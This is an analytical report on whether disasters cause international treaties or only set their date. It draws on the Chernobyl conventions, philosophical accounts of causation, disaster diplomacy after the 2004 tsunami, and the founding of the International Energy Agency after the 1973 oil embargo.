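# Whether disasters cause international agreements or only set their date

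## What it means for a disaster to cause an agreement

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. The agency had already issued guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, as Watanabe noted in *Multilateral conventions* (1987).

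Governments quickly agreed treaties after Chernobyl and several other disasters. There are three main views of what such disasters contribute. The first is that the treaties were coming anyway and the disaster only set the date. The second is that disasters make states accept duties they would otherwise have kept refusing. The third is that an agreement requires both a disaster and earlier preparation. The answer has some practical importance because some people who want binding international rules on artificial intelligence expect an AI disaster to bring them about.

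In this report, a disaster is a sudden harmful event, or the sudden discovery of harm, that draws the attention of many governments at once. A binding agreement is a treaty or other instrument that creates legal duties for the states that accept it. Whether it is called a convention, a protocol or a charter makes no legal difference. Guidelines and most declarations create no such duties.

### The stages of a treaty

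A government or organisation first proposes a treaty, and experts or diplomats then draft the text. Adoption, the next step, is the formal act that fixes the text's form and content. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), a treaty conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. An international organisation usually adopts a treaty by a resolution of one of its organs.

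Adopting a treaty does not bind a state to it, and neither does signing it if the treaty also requires ratification. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, such a signature expresses the state's willingness to continue with the process and obliges it only to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state takes on the treaty's duties when it ratifies. Until then, it has time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. If the treaty allows it, a state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

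The last step is entry into force, which typically happens once a fixed number of states have consented. Some treaties also require that these include states of a certain category. This requirement can create a blocking state, a state whose refusal is enough to stop an agreement or make it pointless.

An agreement can take years to move from one stage to the next. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which requires states to guard nuclear material in international transport, grew out of recommendations that the IAEA issued in 1972. States adopted the convention in 1979, and it entered into force in February 1987, ten months after Chernobyl. The dates alone do not show whether the accident contributed to its entry into force.

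A disaster can put a proposal on the agenda, shorten the drafting, swing votes at adoption, or push legislatures to ratify a text they have ignored for years. Different people have to be persuaded at each stage. Drafting involves a few dozen officials, who may finish while the disaster is still in the news, whereas ratification can depend on a parliament that doesn't get to the subject until two years later.

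Whether Covid-19 "produced a treaty" depends on which stage of the treaty process counts. The World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), more than five years after the outbreak began. In November 2026 governments were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the date for the Assembly to consider the annex.

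### Four effects a disaster may have

A disaster may affect whether states reach an agreement, when they reach it, what it says, and who joins.

A disaster can affect an agreement's date, text and ratification in different ways. It could bring the agreement forward by several years but also weaken it, because hurried negotiators drop whatever they cannot settle quickly. Another disaster might change neither the date nor the text but lead ten more governments to ratify.

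Membership is easy to overlook, since a treaty can be in force for years with very few parties. States adopted the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage in 1963. By Watanabe's list it had ten parties in 1987, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was among them. Although a worldwide convention on nuclear liability existed, it would have done nothing for the victims of an accident in most of the world.

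A claim about the first effect also needs to specify which agreement it means. Before Chernobyl, states had agreed guidelines on notification and assistance, but no binding agreement that covered all of them. People who disagree about whether "the agreement" predated the accident may be talking about two different documents.

### Causing and hastening

Philosophers have studied the general form of this problem, mostly using fires and breakages as examples. Many analyse causation through counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. In the simplest version, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first.

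Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, raised a difficulty for the simple analysis of causation. Heavy rain falls in April, and electrical storms follow in May and June. In June, lightning sets the forest on fire. Without the April rain, the forest would have burned in May. Now suppose that a fire's date is essential to it, so that a May fire and a June fire are different events. Then the June fire would not have occurred without the rain, and the simple analysis implies that the rain caused it. But the rain only delayed the fire by a month, and Bennett thought that no theory should persuade anyone that it caused the fire.

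The natural repair, allowing that the same fire could have happened on another date, gives the wrong answer in other cases. If a man falls onto a lamp at midnight and breaks it, his fall caused its destruction, even if the lamp would have broken within the year anyway. The counterfactual analysis gives that result only if a breakage months later would have been a different event.

Bennett concluded that people count what hastens an event among its causes, but not what delays it. He proposed that to cause a fire is to make the thing burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". He also argued that the counterfactual analysis cannot account for this asymmetry, because it would have to allow that any event could have come earlier than it did but that no event could have come later. This leads to a contradiction when we compare an early fire in one possible history with a late fire in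 another. They are the same event if we start from the late fire, which could have come earlier, but different events if we start from the early fire, which could not have come later.

For treaties, the equivalent of the April rain might be a change of government that delays a negotiation for a year. Nobody would say that it caused the treaty. The equivalent of the lightning is a disaster that brings the signing forward, and most people would call it a cause even if they accepted that the diplomats would eventually have reached an agreement. So a historian can show that Chernobyl only hastened the two conventions without refuting a colleague who says that it caused them, in the ordinary sense of "cause" that Bennett described.

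If changing an event's date is enough to cause it, then anything that shifts the date even slightly is a cause, which makes this sense of "cause" too broad to be much use. The philosopher David Lewis, the best-known defender of the counterfactual analysis, saw that his own approach faced the same objection. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), he gave the example of a poison that enters the blood more slowly on a full stomach, so that the exact time of the victim's death depends on his dinner as well as on the poison. By the same reasoning, an airport strike that delays a signing ceremony by two days is one of the causes of the treaty.

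Counting only hasteners as causes would exclude the strike, but Bennett gave up that restriction. By the time of his *Précis of Events and their Names* (1991), he held that delayers can be causes too. People hesitate to call a delayer a cause because its connection with the eventual outcome is usually long, remote and easy to miss.

Lewis thought it indeterminate how much delay turns one event into another, because people have never made up their minds about it. If the outlaw Ned Kelly had not been hanged, he would still have died eventually, but that would have been a different death. Yet in the longer version of *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis recalled postponing a seminar talk of his own from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place.

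Suppose that without Chernobyl, states would have adopted a convention on early notification in 1995, with much the same articles. If conventions are like the seminar talk, this would be the 1986 convention nine years late, and the accident changed only its date. If they are more like Kelly's death, it would be a different convention, and the 1986 one exists because of the accident. Comparing the articles would not settle which view is right. The Soviet Union signed in 1986 but no longer existed in 1995, so different governments would have negotiated even an identical text, and it would have bound a different set of states.

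Lewis took no position on whether two such events are the same. He used "alterations" for the slightly different ways an event might have gone, whether or not they count as the same event. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be a substantial range of alterations of event C, none too far from what actually happened, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be alterations of event E, at least some of which differ. C influences E if E₁ would have occurred given C₁, E₂ given C₂, and so on. Changing whether, when or how C happens then changes whether, when or how E happens.

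In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who always obey the senior officer. The soldiers advance, and they would have advanced if either man had kept quiet. But the major's order has the influence, because the soldiers would have retreated if he had shouted "Retreat!", whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

Influence comes in degrees, so it is more useful for explaining treaties than a yes-or-no test of causation. We can hold the earlier guidelines, the negotiating body and the governments' interests fixed and vary the accident by making it smaller, keeping the fallout inside one country, moving it to 1990 or removing it. Then we can hold the accident fixed and vary the preparation. If the date of the convention changes with the accident and its wording changes mainly with the preparation, the accident had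 a large influence on the date and a small one on the content. By this measure, the airport strike ranks last among the causes, even if it made some difference.

A disaster can cause an agreement that would have been adopted anyway. In an example from the same paper, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Still, less depends on the disaster when the agreement has another route to adoption, and that is probably more useful to know for someone deciding whether to draft a treaty now or wait for a disaster.

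The term "hastening" is best reserved for making an agreement come sooner than it otherwise would have. The stronger claim is that without the disaster, no comparable agreement would have come at all, or none for a very long time. Both claims are counterfactual, and Lewis thought that historical counterfactuals over any considerable interval become so speculative that we can know little about them. Nine years is long enough for this problem to arise. Formal tests of these claims need a firmer starting point, and the best candidate is the state of the negotiations on the day before the disaster.

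### Ripeness

An agreement is ripe if, before the disaster, it already had most of the following:

- A draft text, or something close enough to one that negotiators could start from its wording.
- A body to negotiate in, with members, procedures and a secretariat.
- Agreed facts about the harm and what produces it.
- An affordable way to comply, so that accepting the duty does not mean giving up something governments or industries cannot replace.
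- No determined opponent able to block it.

This is a rough count, and the markers are not of equal weight. A single blocking state can make the other four worthless.

In 1924 the League of Nations set up a committee of seventeen experts to report which questions of international law were "sufficiently ripe" for agreement, according to the International Law Commission's *League of Nations Codification Conference* (2023). The experts judged five topics ripe, and the League's Assembly sent three of them to a conference of forty-seven governments at The Hague in 1930. Of the three, only nationality produced any treaties. The delegates got no further than provisional draft articles on territorial waters, and they could not adopt even a recommendation on the responsibility of states for damage to foreigners.

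A judgement of ripeness made in advance is useful because it can turn out wrong. The Hague topics would also have scored badly on the first marker. The experts had wanted draft conventions, but the preparatory committee had instructions to write up only points of agreement and divergence. The missing drafts cannot fully explain the outcome, since the same preparations produced the nationality treaties.

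Research on how wars end uses "ripe" differently. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) calls a conflict ripe for negotiation when both sides see themselves in a painful deadlock and also see a possible way out. A recent or impending catastrophe can strengthen that perception, so for Zartman it may be part of ripeness itself. The definition used here must exclude the disaster, because otherwise researchers could not separate the disaster's contribution from what was already in place. Zartman's requirement that researchers be able to identify ripeness independently of whether a settlement followed still applies, since without it the idea is a tautology.

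For treaties, the rule means scoring the five markers only from records that predate the disaster, such as dated drafts, minutes, cost estimates and statements of position. A researcher who starts from a signed treaty can easily find the working paper that led to it, while similar papers behind failed proposals go unread, so every success looks ripe.

Scoring conditions after a disaster also favours the view that disasters only set dates. Suppose a government opposed a treaty until an accident and gave way a month later. A researcher who scores its position at the time of signing will find no opponent, call the agreement ripe, and conclude that the accident only set the date. The same mistake can happen with agreement on the facts when the disaster is itself the discovery of a harm, since the parties may have agreed only because of that discovery.

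Early records also have gaps, and the fifth marker is probably the hardest to score from them, because a government with no draft to consider has little reason to record its refusal.

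## The view that disasters only set the date

When states sign a treaty soon after a disaster, someone has often been working on it for years. The IAEA's guidelines predated Chernobyl, and governments had adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer before they learned of the ozone hole. People who think that disasters only set the date start from records like these, but their argument depends on more than old drafts. In its strongest form it has three premises:

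- Officials and experts had already done most of the work on the agreements that follow disasters.
- Where nobody has done that work, similar disasters yield little.
- Triggers are common, so if one disaster had not happened, some other event would soon have served as the occasion.

If all this is true, then without the disaster, states would have adopted much the same agreement a little later, after the next accident or scare. This conclusion depends more than people tend to notice on the premise that such triggers keep occurring, because without them states might never adopt a finished draft.

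### What disasters do for diplomacy

The main evidence on preparation comes from "disaster diplomacy", the study of how disasters, and efforts to prevent or relieve them, affect conflict and cooperation. Ilan Kelman reviewed the field's case studies in *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?* (E-International Relations). He concluded that disasters do not start peace processes but can speed up or support one that already has some basis, though only for weeks or months. Over longer periods, a change of leader, an old grievance or the benefits someone gains from a conflict matter more. *Disaster Diplomacy for Asia and the Middle East* (Kelman, Gaillard and Klimesova, 2016) reported that no case study had found a disaster that created a new diplomatic initiative.

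Greece and Turkey are the usual example of successful disaster diplomacy. Earthquakes struck the two countries three weeks apart in 1999, and each sent the other generous help. *Disaster-related Science Diplomacy* (Kontar, Beer and colleagues, 2018) credits this help with supporting a rapprochement already under way. But Kelman cites work by James Ker-Lindsay on how public enthusiasm after the earthquakes nearly derailed the careful approach the two governments had been taking.

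The many disasters in the Philippines have done almost nothing to help its peace negotiators. The army and the communist New People's Army have often agreed to stop fighting after a typhoon or an eruption, but according to Kelman and colleagues, no such truce lasted longer than a few days or weeks. When the Bulusan volcano erupted in 2006 and 2010, the ceasefires covered only the delivery of relief, and only while the eruption continued. After four typhoons set off deadly mudslides in late 2004, the government blamed the rebels for illegal logging, and the rebels blamed the government for permitting legal logging.

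Existing contacts are not enough either. American and Cuban scientists cooperated on storm forecasting through decades without diplomatic relations, yet the United States refused Cuban help after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

### One tsunami and two wars

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Indonesia sent tsunamis across the Indian Ocean. Indonesia and Sri Lanka had the highest death tolls, and in both countries the waves devastated regions where the government had been fighting an insurgency for decades.

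In Aceh, at the northern end of Sumatra, the Indonesian government and the rebels signed a peace agreement on 15 August 2005. The peace has lasted despite occasional violence. In Sri Lanka the two sides quarrelled over the distribution of aid and access to areas outside government control, and they broke the deals they reached. In November 2005 Sri Lankans elected a president who had campaigned on ending the conflict by force, which the army did in 2009.

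Kelman attributes the difference to conditions before the tsunami. In Aceh, negotiations had started on 24 December, two days before it struck. In Sri Lanka, the parties distrusted each other, some leaders owed their power to the conflict, and there was concern that dealing with the rebels would make them look legitimate.

This fits the view that disasters only set the date, but doesn't support it very strongly. Two days of talks is not much preparation. Kelman points out that many earlier efforts in Aceh had failed, and he accepts that we will never know whether these talks would have succeeded without the tsunami. Sri Lanka had also made some preparation. The government and the Tamil Tigers had signed a ceasefire in 2002 and held several rounds of talks with Norwegian mediators before the Tigers withdrew in 2003. Sri Lanka may have been better prepared on paper than Aceh, but it lacked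 leaders who wanted a settlement, so we learn more from the comparison about determined opponents than about drafts and negotiating bodies.

Both wars were internal conflicts, and the Aceh agreement was not a treaty between states. It needed the consent of only one government and one rebel movement, whereas a worldwide convention needs the consent of dozens of governments and, in many countries, of parliament too. The Aceh agreement also wasn't about tsunamis, while the conventions that followed Chernobyl were about nuclear accidents. A disaster is probably more likely to persuade governments to act on the kind of harm it has just demonstrated than to settle an old territorial dispute. If so, the poor record of disaster diplomacy understates how much disasters can help bring about treaties.

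### Whether ripeness is only visible afterwards

Kelman's idea of a pre-existing basis is very broad. In the E-International Relations article, he counts ongoing negotiations, but also cultural connections and trade links, which almost any two neighbouring countries have. A researcher can always find some basis for a reconciliation that succeeds, and can say the basis was too weak if it fails, so it is hard to see what result would count against the theory. Kontar and colleagues, including Kelman, acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted theory and no agreed measure of success.

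Critics have made a similar complaint about Zartman's theory of when wars are ripe for negotiation. Zartman answers that ripeness should be judged by independent signs, such as what leaders say about the losses from fighting on. He adds that ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations to begin but does not guarantee that they will begin or succeed. Serious negotiations that began without any signs of ripeness would therefore count against the theory, but it still cannot predict when a ripe moment will come.

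The view that disasters only set the date must also be open to refutation. A single clear case of a disaster that led to a binding agreement when governments had no draft, no forum and no agreed facts would refute the claim that disasters always yield little without such preparation. It would not refute a weaker claim about most disasters. Research on disaster diplomacy has one advantage here, since it includes failures such as Sri Lanka. But Kelman warns that nobody has yet explored many of the historical archives, so there may be such a case that nobody has looked for.

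### Whether another trigger would have come

The best-known statement of the idea that triggers are replaceable comes from the Vietnam War. In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked American forces at Pleiku in South Vietnam, and the United States soon began regular bombing of the North. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, reportedly remarked, "Pleikus are streetcars. If you are waiting for one, it will come along." *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) quotes the remark second-hand, from a 1972 book by the journalist David Halberstam.

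Bundy's own records support the idea, whatever his exact words were. He was visiting Vietnam at the time of the attack and came back with a memo that recommended bombing. In the memo, *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, he justified the policy by the whole Viet Cong campaign in the South, not by any one attack. Bundy (1969), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalled that Johnson read the memo in his bedroom that night and asked, to Bundy's surprise, whether they hadn't already decided all that.

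Johnson had done nothing about an earlier attack, at Bien Hoa, a few days before the presidential election of November 1964. Bundy thought he would have reacted on almost any other date. The Gulf of Tonkin resolution of August 1964, in which Congress authorised the use of force, had a similar history. Officials had long considered such a resolution, but asking for one would have meant a long and unpleasant debate. After reports of an attack on American ships, Johnson could get it quickly, so he did.

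The Vietnam case suits the argument unusually well, because Johnson was deciding for a single government and his wartime enemy provided a new provocation every few months. Goertz and Levy argue more generally that when an outcome needs two conditions, people treat the rarer one as the more important cause. If a smoker's house has a gas leak and explodes, they blame the leak, because he lights matches all the time. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, they blame the careless worker who lit a cigarette. For treaties, part of the dispute is therefore a factual question about whether suitable disasters or prepared agreements are rarer.

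The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow thinks scholars take triggers, or "catalysts", too much for granted. In *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change* (2000), and again in a chapter of Goertz and Levy's book, he disagrees with some historians who hold that another crisis would soon have started the First World War if the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo had not. He argues that the assassination changed the situation in Vienna and Berlin in six ways, all of them probably necessary for war. It both removed the Archduke, who had been the main voice for peace in Vienna, and let the German chancellor win the support of the socialists, which few other crises would have done.

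Lebow also thinks that the underlying conditions for war coincided for only about two years. By 1917 Germany would have had to abandon its plan to defeat France and Russia one after the other, which would have removed much of its reason to strike early. The Archduke and his wife might have left Sarajevo alive if their driver had kept to the planned route.

He contrasts politics with a nuclear chain reaction. A critical mass of uranium contains trillions of atoms, so physicists can assume that enough of them will decay to start the reaction. International politics has few actors, and nothing ensures that one of them will provide a trigger in time.

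Levy finds most of this compelling but rejects the conclusion. He argues that German leaders could see their military position getting worse and would therefore have found another opportunity before it was too late. This is a better argument than pointing out that crises are frequent, because people who want the outcome look for a trigger. Lebow accepts that some leaders behave this way, citing Johnson in 1964. He distinguishes them from leaders who see their situation differently because of the event, as he believes happened in Vienna after Sarajevo.

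The streetcar argument therefore works best for governments that already want a treaty and need an occasion to sign it, because almost any accident can provide one. If a government will change its mind only after a particular kind of catastrophe, a smaller or different disaster won't be enough.

The length of the delay also matters, because the preparation may not stay usable until the next disaster. Suppose that suitable disasters arrive at random, one every D years on average, and that the preparation stays usable for W years. The chance that at least one disaster arrives in time is then 1 − e^(−W/D). With an attack every three months and two years in which to respond, the chance is above 99.9 per cent. Severe reactor accidents are much rarer. The next one comparable in scale to Chernobyl was at Fukushima in 2011, 25 years later. One interval cannot establish a rate, but if 25 years is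 roughly right, and a draft stays usable for ten years before its supporters retire and its text goes out of date, the chance is about 33 per cent.

Smaller accidents might also prompt an agreement, which would raise the figure. If a draft never went out of date, a disaster would eventually prompt its adoption, but the average wait would be 25 years. Saying that Chernobyl "only" set the date would then be technically correct but not very informative.

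Missing triggers also make the historical record hard to interpret. Lebow points out that when no war breaks out, all the underlying causes may have been present and only the catalyst missing. The same could be true of treaties. If a good draft treaty goes unadopted for thirty years because no accident prompts states to act, historians are likely to conclude that states were not ready for the treaty.

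### Agreements reached without a disaster

Governments that want a treaty can set a date for negotiations without waiting for a disaster. In 1992 representatives of 178 countries met in Rio de Janeiro for the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development. The process produced three conventions, on climate change, biological diversity and desertification, although states did not adopt the last until 1994. In the introduction to his book on change in environmental institutions, Manulak (2022) finds no shock or crisis that explains the timing. Most of the problems had been developing for at least a decade, and the proposed reforms had been prominent for at least five years. The conference took place in 1992 mainly because that was twenty years after the UN's environmental conference in Stockholm.

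Manulak explains this as a problem of coordination. Changing an international institution takes a lot of political and analytical work, and a government hesitates to do its share unless it expects others to do theirs at the same time. A prominent date gives them all the same moment to aim for. More than a third of the UN's environmental treaties of global scope date from two two-year periods, one in the early 1970s and the other in the early 1990s. In Manulak's account, a visible crisis often works the same way, by drawing everyone's attention to weaknesses that had existed for years.

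This supports the view that disasters only set the date, because if a disaster had not happened, an anniversary or a conference could have provided the occasion for an agreement instead. Anniversaries occur regularly, and a government can propose a conference at any time.

Two older treaties also came about without a disaster. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a programme of joint research, brought Soviet and Western scientists together during the Cold War. Kontar and colleagues credit it with leading to the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made binding a set of principles that the UN General Assembly had largely declared in 1963. The space treaty is a weaker example because the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had probably made both superpowers more willing to negotiate.

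States can reach a binding agreement without a shock, but the treaties that followed disasters might still have needed one, because they may have faced obstacles that the others did not. Governments had little money at stake in Antarctica or in orbit. A climate convention could have been very expensive, but the one states signed at Rio set no binding limits on emissions. An anniversary can bring governments to a conference, but it gives them no new reason to accept a costly duty.

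There is not always a disaster to set the date. Acid rain built up gradually over North America, and according to Manulak, the Canadian government struggled for decades to get the United States to focus on it. The two countries signed an air quality agreement in 1991 without a disaster, though a sudden one might have led to an agreement many years earlier.

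## The view that disasters change what states will accept

Governments often fail to reach an agreement even when all of them would gain from it. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young argued that an outside shock makes them more likely to succeed. He was writing about regimes, which are the principles, rules and procedures that states have agreed on for a particular subject. A regime usually includes at least one treaty.

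Young thought that bargaining over a regime differs from ordinary bargaining because it normally needs the consent of every government taking part, and because the negotiators do not know all the options or how their own countries would fare under them. This uncertainty can help because a government that cannot tell whether it will gain or lose has a reason to look for rules it could accept either way. But talks easily turn into a contest over who gets what, and then they stall. A shock can break the deadlock by drawing the negotiators' attention back to their shared interests.

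A stronger version of the view is that without the disaster, some governments would have kept refusing to agree, however good the draft was and however many conferences they attended. Its proponents most often cite Chernobyl.

Shocks can also make a government less willing to be bound. Young noted that they may affect existing regimes differently from new ones, and gave the example of the North Pacific fur seal. A 1984 protocol would have extended the regime that protected the seals, but the United States refused to ratify it. Many people put the refusal down to a sharp fall in the number of seals, which had helped convince American animal rights advocates that the regime was inadequate.

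### A test on five cases

In *Polar politics*, Young and Osherenko (1993) worked with researchers from the United States, Canada, Russia and Norway to test hypotheses about how regimes form. They applied the same hypotheses to five cases: fur seals, the Svalbard islands, polar bears, the ozone layer, and arctic haze, which is air pollution that drifts north from industrial regions. States had created a regime in every case except arctic haze.

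The clearest result was that the cases gave little support to a rival theory, which holds that a regime needs a single dominant state to create it. Combinations of factors explained the outcomes better. The researchers found evidence against only two of their own hypotheses, each in just one case.

This record does little to confirm Young's claim that shocks make negotiations more likely to succeed. No single case can contradict a claim about likelihood. A proper test would compare how often negotiations succeed with and without a shock, and five cases with one failure are far too few for that.

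The First World War both delayed the agreement on Svalbard and changed its content. It stopped the talks on the islands for six years, according to Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) in *The Study of International Regimes*, and the regime of 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914. Diplomats had planned to put the islands under a joint administration, with no state holding sovereignty, but the 1920 treaty gave them to Norway. Like the tsunami in Aceh, however, the war had nothing to do with the subject of the agreement.

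Levy and colleagues also advised against searching for conditions that every successful negotiation must meet, because states can form a regime in several ways. By that reasoning, treaties signed without a disaster, such as the Rio conventions, do not refute the view.

### Uncertainty and expert advice

The best-known explanation of why a shock might open governments to persuasion comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Officials normally follow established policies and have a settled idea of their country's interests. After a shock, those policies have visibly failed and leaders may no longer know what would serve their country, so they turn to recognised experts on the problem. If experts in different countries already agree about what causes the harm and how to reduce it, their governments will receive similar advice, and positions that were far apart can converge. Haas calls such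 a network of experts an epistemic community.

Levy and colleagues thought arguments of this kind needed much more development before anyone could test them properly. One difficulty is that a government can choose its advisers. If it consults scientists who favour a treaty shortly before signing one, the scientists may have changed its mind, or it may have consulted them because it had already decided to sign.

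Haas's argument also supports the view less than it first seems to, because experts who have not yet agreed cannot give governments the same advice. A shock would then change what states will accept only where somebody had already established the facts.

Young and Haas both rely on uncertainty, but in Young's account negotiators are unsure who will gain or lose from an agreement, while in Haas's leaders are unsure what to do. A disaster can make leaders less certain about policy while making it much clearer which countries are exposed, which would help the experts but make bargaining harder. In *Sugaring off*, a review of his own career, Young (2012) still listed uncertainty among his main findings. He proposed that high uncertainty changes how costs and benefits are usually calculated in forming a regime, which leaves open whether it makes agreement easier.

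### How a shock could change a government's position

A disaster could change a government's estimate of the risk, make refusing an agreement unpopular at home, weaken the agreement's opponents, or bring the decision to the head of government. Several of these can happen at once, but each should leave different evidence in the records.

A government that thought the harm unlikely or small may learn from the disaster that it was wrong. Its files should then contain higher risk estimates after the disaster than before it, and its position should change only after the new estimates. Governments that already thought the risk was high should hardly change their positions. The new position should also outlast the news coverage, since the evidence will be just as good a year later. If a government's experts had predicted an accident of about that size, and it had believed them, then it learned little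 from the accident and something else must explain a sudden change of policy.

A disaster may also make it politically too risky for ministers to reject a treaty, even if their opinion of it has not changed. If so, officials should still be objecting in internal memos after the government has announced its support. Governments close to an election should change position first. Support should fade once the public loses interest, and parliament may never ratify a treaty that the government has signed.

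A government that consents because refusal would look bad will probably prefer an agreement that requires little of it. The International Renewable Energy Agency, founded in 2009, is an example of such reluctant consent, though no disaster prompted it. Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2011), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex*, report that the United States never favoured the agency but thought blocking it would be politically unwise. American officials trusted that it would remain unimportant at its headquarters in Abu Dhabi.

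Opponents of an agreement may lose money, allies or credibility in a disaster. Evidence of this would be a leading company breaking with its trade association, or a lobby dropping an argument it had used for years. This retreat should come before the government changes its position. If it comes afterwards, the opponents were probably adjusting to a decision they had lost. A shock may also remove opponents from the negotiations. Germany and Russia took part in the 1914 talks on Svalbard, but after the war and the Russian revolution, neither signed the treaty in 1920.

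In the last mechanism, a disaster moves the decision from technical officials to heads of government. Technical officials usually have a narrow brief and cannot trade a concession on oil for one on defence. A head of government can do so, and can also overrule a ministry that objects. If this happened, the record should show instructions from the leader's office, more senior delegates, and concessions that the officials had earlier said they had no authority to make.

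The annual summits of the Group of Seven (G7), the large industrial democracies, provide some evidence on leaders' attention. Colgan and colleagues counted the energy commitments made at each summit as a sign of how dissatisfied the oil-importing countries were. There were 3 in 1975, 5 in 1977 and 17 in 1978. The number rose to 25 in 1980, after the Iranian revolution had pushed up oil prices, then fell to 9 in 1981 and 1 in 1982. If leaders lose interest this quickly, negotiators who depend on them have two or three years at most.

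The first big rise came at the July 1978 summit, before strikes in Iran disrupted its oil exports that autumn. Leaders had therefore taken up energy again without a new crisis, which does not fit a simple explanation based on shocks. Summit commitments are also only pledges, and a government that makes many of them may be avoiding a binding agreement.

### The oil embargo of 1973

The treaty that founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) is a useful test because the main oil-importing countries had done little together before the oil shock. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which most of them belonged, had rules for stockpiling oil and sharing it in a shortage, but only for its European members. Colgan and colleagues write that the main consuming countries saw no need for a separate energy organisation. In 1970 the United States still produced 85 per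 cent of the oil it used.

The United States was already becoming more vulnerable to an oil crisis. American oil production peaked in 1970, and a year later Texas regulators allowed wells to run at full capacity for the first time in a quarter of a century. The country then had no spare production to release if supplies were cut. By 1973 the members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) were producing more than half the world's oil.

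In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers placed an embargo on the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. They also cut production, and world supplies fell by about 9 per cent between October and December. The consuming countries had a common interest in sharing oil, but at first they competed for it. Some restricted their own exports or pressed oil companies for preferential treatment, and companies from the larger countries bid up prices. Because they could see that they were not the targets, several European governments distanced themselves from the Dutch to placate the Arab producers.

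The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, wanted an organisation openly opposed to OPEC. European governments and Japan, which were more vulnerable to a loss of supplies, refused. In November 1974 sixteen countries agreed on a less confrontational programme. The IEA would run it as an autonomous agency of the OECD. Each member had to hold a reserve equal to 60 days of net oil imports, later raised to 90. If supplies fell by at least 7 per cent, the members would share their oil. Large oil companies had to provide information, including confidential data.

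Stockpiling and sharing were already familiar ideas in Europe, so the main change was that they now bound the United States and Japan too. Of the markers of ripeness, negotiators had a suitable organisation and an affordable way to comply, but no draft that covered the largest consumers. American officials may have been starting to accept the idea as imports rose. Still, states reached agreement within about a year of the embargo, after two decades without sustained cooperation, which is better evidence for this view than most rapid treaties provide.

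The most plausible mechanism is a change in beliefs. The 1973 oil embargo showed that exporters would cut supplies for political reasons and that the United States could no longer make up the shortfall. It is harder to argue that governments joined the International Energy Agency because refusing had become too politically damaging at home. France stayed out to protect its relations with Arab countries, and did not join until 1992. The G7 summits cannot have moved the decision to heads of government, since the first was held in 1975, a year after the agency was founded. The shock persuaded the European members and Japan to share oil in an emergency, but not to confront the exporters.

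The date of an agreement is weak evidence of what caused it. For example, Latin American countries created their own energy organisation in November 1973, a month after the oil embargo began. According to Colgan and colleagues, this was not a direct response to the embargo, because talks had been going on for months. Yet in their summary of the evidence, they list the organisation with the IEA as something oil-importing countries did in response to high prices.

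That summary covers eight periods from 1965 to 2010. The theory is that governments put up with existing institutions until results fall well short of what they are used to. Importers become dissatisfied when oil prices are high, and exporters when they are low. A large enough group of dissatisfied states may then change the institutions, adapting an existing organisation if they want similar things and creating a new one if they do not. Seven of the eight periods fit the theory. The exception is the mid-1980s, when prices collapsed but OPEC changed little, possibly because two of its main members, Iran and Iraq, were at war.

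Colgan and colleagues conclude that strong dissatisfaction is necessary for such change but not sufficient. They present this as an interpretation of the history, not a test, and it rests on periods they defined in hindsight. Their evidence combines sudden shocks with slow pressure. The renewable energy agency is a case of slow pressure. The idea dated from at least 1980 but made little progress until oil prices had been climbing for several years. Research linking warming to water treaties also concerns slow stress. It may help explain why states cooperate as water becomes scarcer, but it is not evidence about sudden disasters.

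### When timing is part of the outcome

Someone who thinks that disasters only set dates can reply that a later oil shock could have had the same effect as the 1973 embargo. The Iranian revolution caused one only about five years later, and importing countries might have founded something much like the International Energy Agency then. This is plausible, and few other cases have such a good alternative trigger.

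One answer is that the date itself is worth explaining. Levy and colleagues treat the time states take to form a regime as an outcome in its own right, and they note that negotiations often last two decades or more. In the meantime, people continue to suffer the harm that an agreement would prevent. If that harm grows by 5 per cent a year, the total over a nine-year delay would be about eleven times the harm done in the first year. If it comes from pollution that stays in the air or the sea for decades, part of the damage would continue after states had agreed.

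The date of an agreement can also permanently affect its rules. Votes on the IEA's governing board depend largely on how much oil each member imported in 1973. Members tried several times in the 1990s to redistribute the votes, but failed. Colgan and colleagues calculated that using imports from 2005 would have given South Korea and Spain many more votes, and the United States, Britain and Canada fewer. An agency founded after the Iranian revolution would presumably have used a later year.

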